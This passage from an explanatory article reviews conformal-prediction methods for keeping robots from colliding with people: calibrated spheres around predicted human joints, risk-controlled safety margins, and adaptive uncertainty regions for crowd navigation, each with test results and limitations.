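The software divides each past error by the uncertainty the network had estimated for it, ranks the results, and picks the value that covers the chosen share of them, here 99.99%. It then multiplies that value by the current uncertainty to get the radius of a sphere around each joint. If the value is 4, a clearly visible hand with an uncertainty of 3 centimetres gets a radius of 12 centimetres, and a half-hidden hand with an uncertainty of 10 centimetres gets a radius of 40.

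In tests, joints fell outside their spheres 0.016% of the time, more often than the intended 0.01%. The researchers had calibrated the spheres on one person's movements and tested them on another's, so the errors weren't strictly exchangeable. The 0.01% target applies to a single joint at a single moment. Each prediction has 130 spheres, so the chance that at least one misses is much higher, and the researchers put it at no more than 1.3%.

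Most failed predictions are harmless because the arm is somewhere else. To estimate how many would matter, Thumm and colleagues replayed them in simulation at 265 billion random positions around a moving arm. In four of these, the arm touched the person during a movement that the monitor had approved. From this they calculated, with 99.999% confidence, a rate of at most 0.95 dangerous failures per million hours, just under the limit of one for the usual target safety level for collaborative robots. When they replaced the ranked errors with a standard bell-curve formula, the number of approved contacts rose from 4 to 24,722.

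This strongly demonstrates why calibration matters, but the rate is specific to the test conditions. The simulated person was in the arm's path for 2.3 minutes per hour, and someone who worked closely with the arm would be there much longer. Because the human movements were replayed, the person couldn't react to the arm. The researchers also left out movements faster than 2 metres per second, which may well matter most in an accident.

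The monitor's detector for unfamiliar images and movements could tell pictures of tigers from pictures of people almost perfectly. But it removed only two of the 436 predictions that failed in the test, because it classed the input for the other 434 as familiar. A check like this can catch a broken camera or a strange scene, but it can't replace good predictions of ordinary people who do something unexpected.

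### Limiting how large the errors are

With a circle, a miss of one centimetre counts the same as a miss of one metre. *Safe Probabilistic Planning for Human-Robot Interaction using Conformal Risk Control* (Gonzales, Mizuta and colleagues, 2026) uses a related method that limits the average size of errors instead of their frequency.

Their robot calculates a safety value for each action it could take. The value depends on its distance from a pedestrian and on how fast that distance is shrinking, and the robot avoids actions for which the value is negative. It can still approach someone, but it has to slow down as it gets closer. Since the value depends on what the pedestrian does next, the robot has to use a prediction, and it requires the predicted value to exceed a margin. The designers then look at past predictions and calculate

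excess = max(0, |true value − predicted value| − margin)

They choose the smallest margin that keeps the average excess at or below 0.01. Suppose four past predictions were wrong by 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.8. A margin of 0.76 leaves an excess of 0.04 on the last one and none on the others, so the average is 0.01. (The full method adds a small correction for the limited number of predictions.)

Gonzales and colleagues point out that data from an interaction aren't exchangeable, because each state depends on what the robot and the person did before. They therefore give more weight to more recent errors. The guarantee then includes a penalty for how far the data depart from exchangeability. The penalty is hard to calculate, but they expect it to be small if behaviour changes gradually, which isn't the case when someone suddenly starts to run.

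A small neural network learns to set the margin according to the situation, so the robot keeps a larger margin when people are harder to predict. The researchers tested it in 500 simulated runs through crowds whose movements followed a model learned from real pedestrians.

| Margin | Collided | Broke the safety condition | Reached the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.8% | 81.4% | 96.4% |
| Fixed | 10.2% | 49.0% | 31.6% |
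| Adapted to the situation | 3.0% | 53.2% | 84.8% |

The adaptive margin prevented most of the collisions, and the robot still usually reached its destination. The fixed margin had to be large enough for the hardest situations, and it made the robot freeze or run out of time in most runs.

These are useful improvements, but the robot still broke its safety condition in more than half of the runs. The researchers had aimed for 99% safety and attribute the shortfall partly to the network's imperfect choice of margin. The 99% target also applies to a single step of a tenth of a second. If every step carried an independent 1% risk, the chance of at least one violation in eight seconds would be 55%.

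A small average excess also does not by itself guarantee the promised rate. If the average excess is 0.01, an excess above 1 can happen at most 1% of the time, but smaller ones could be frequent. The proof adds an extra margin to cover these, which would be at least 1 for a rate of 99%, but the control algorithm, as Gonzales and colleagues write it out, uses only the learned margin. They also warn that the method will perform worse if people behave differently than in the data, since the margins, the predictions and the network all come from recordings or simulations made in advance.

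### Regions that grow after a miss

Yao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Generalizable Safety in Crowd Navigation via Conformal Uncertainty Handling*, let the regions change while the robot moves. Each time the robot learns where a pedestrian went, it updates the radius r:

new r = r + g × (miss − m)

Here miss is 1 if she was outside the circle and 0 if she was inside, m is the acceptable miss rate, and g sets the size of the change. If m is 10% and g is 10 centimetres, a miss enlarges the radius by 9 centimetres and a hit shrinks it by 1. The radius stays level only if there are nine hits for every miss, so in the long run the miss rate settles near 10%. This result doesn't require the errors to be exchangeable.

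The error bound holds only over the long run, however, and the circle can adapt too slowly when a person's behaviour changes suddenly. If the radius is 60 centimetres and someone starts running, so that the errors jump to 1 metre, the circle misses her five times in a row before it is large enough. A larger g would shorten the delay but make the circle's size fluctuate more in normal conditions. Yao and colleagues run several estimates with different values of g and favour whichever has worked best recently.

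Their robot learns to navigate by trial and error in a simulated room with 20 pedestrians. It receives the predicted positions and radii as input, and its training limits how far it may intrude into the circles. The researchers tested it in crowds where a fifth of the pedestrians could move at up to 2 metres per second, twice the robot's top speed. CrowdNav++ and SafeCrowdNav are earlier robots that learned in a similar way without these circles.

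| Robot | Success in the familiar crowd | Success with rushing pedestrians | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regions and training limit, simple predictor | 96.0% | 87.1% | 9.0 |
| Regions and training limit, neural predictor | 96.9% | 87.2% | 9.8 |
| Regions as input only | 94.1% | 77.0% | 17.1 |
| No regions | 92.7% | 74.2% | 18.5 |
| CrowdNav++ | 86.1% | 73.2% | 12.9 |
| SafeCrowdNav | 89.1% | 69.7% | 19.4 |

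The regions alone made little difference to the drop. Most of the improvement came from training the robot to stay out of them. The simple predictor, which assumes that each person keeps walking at a constant velocity, did about as well as the neural one, so handling the errors mattered more here than the choice of predictor. The robot also did better than the other learned robots when pedestrians walked in groups, with a success rate of about 94%.

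The safer robot was also slower, taking 17.5 seconds on average to reach its goal in the familiar crowd, compared with 12.9 for the version without regions. Yao and colleagues also tested the method on a real wheeled robot among pedestrians, without further training, but give no collision rate for those trials.

With rushing pedestrians, the robot still collided in about 13% of runs, up from 3–4% in the familiar crowd. The overall miss rate could stay close to its target despite these collisions because it weights every prediction for every pedestrian equally, and most predictions are for people who never come near the robot.
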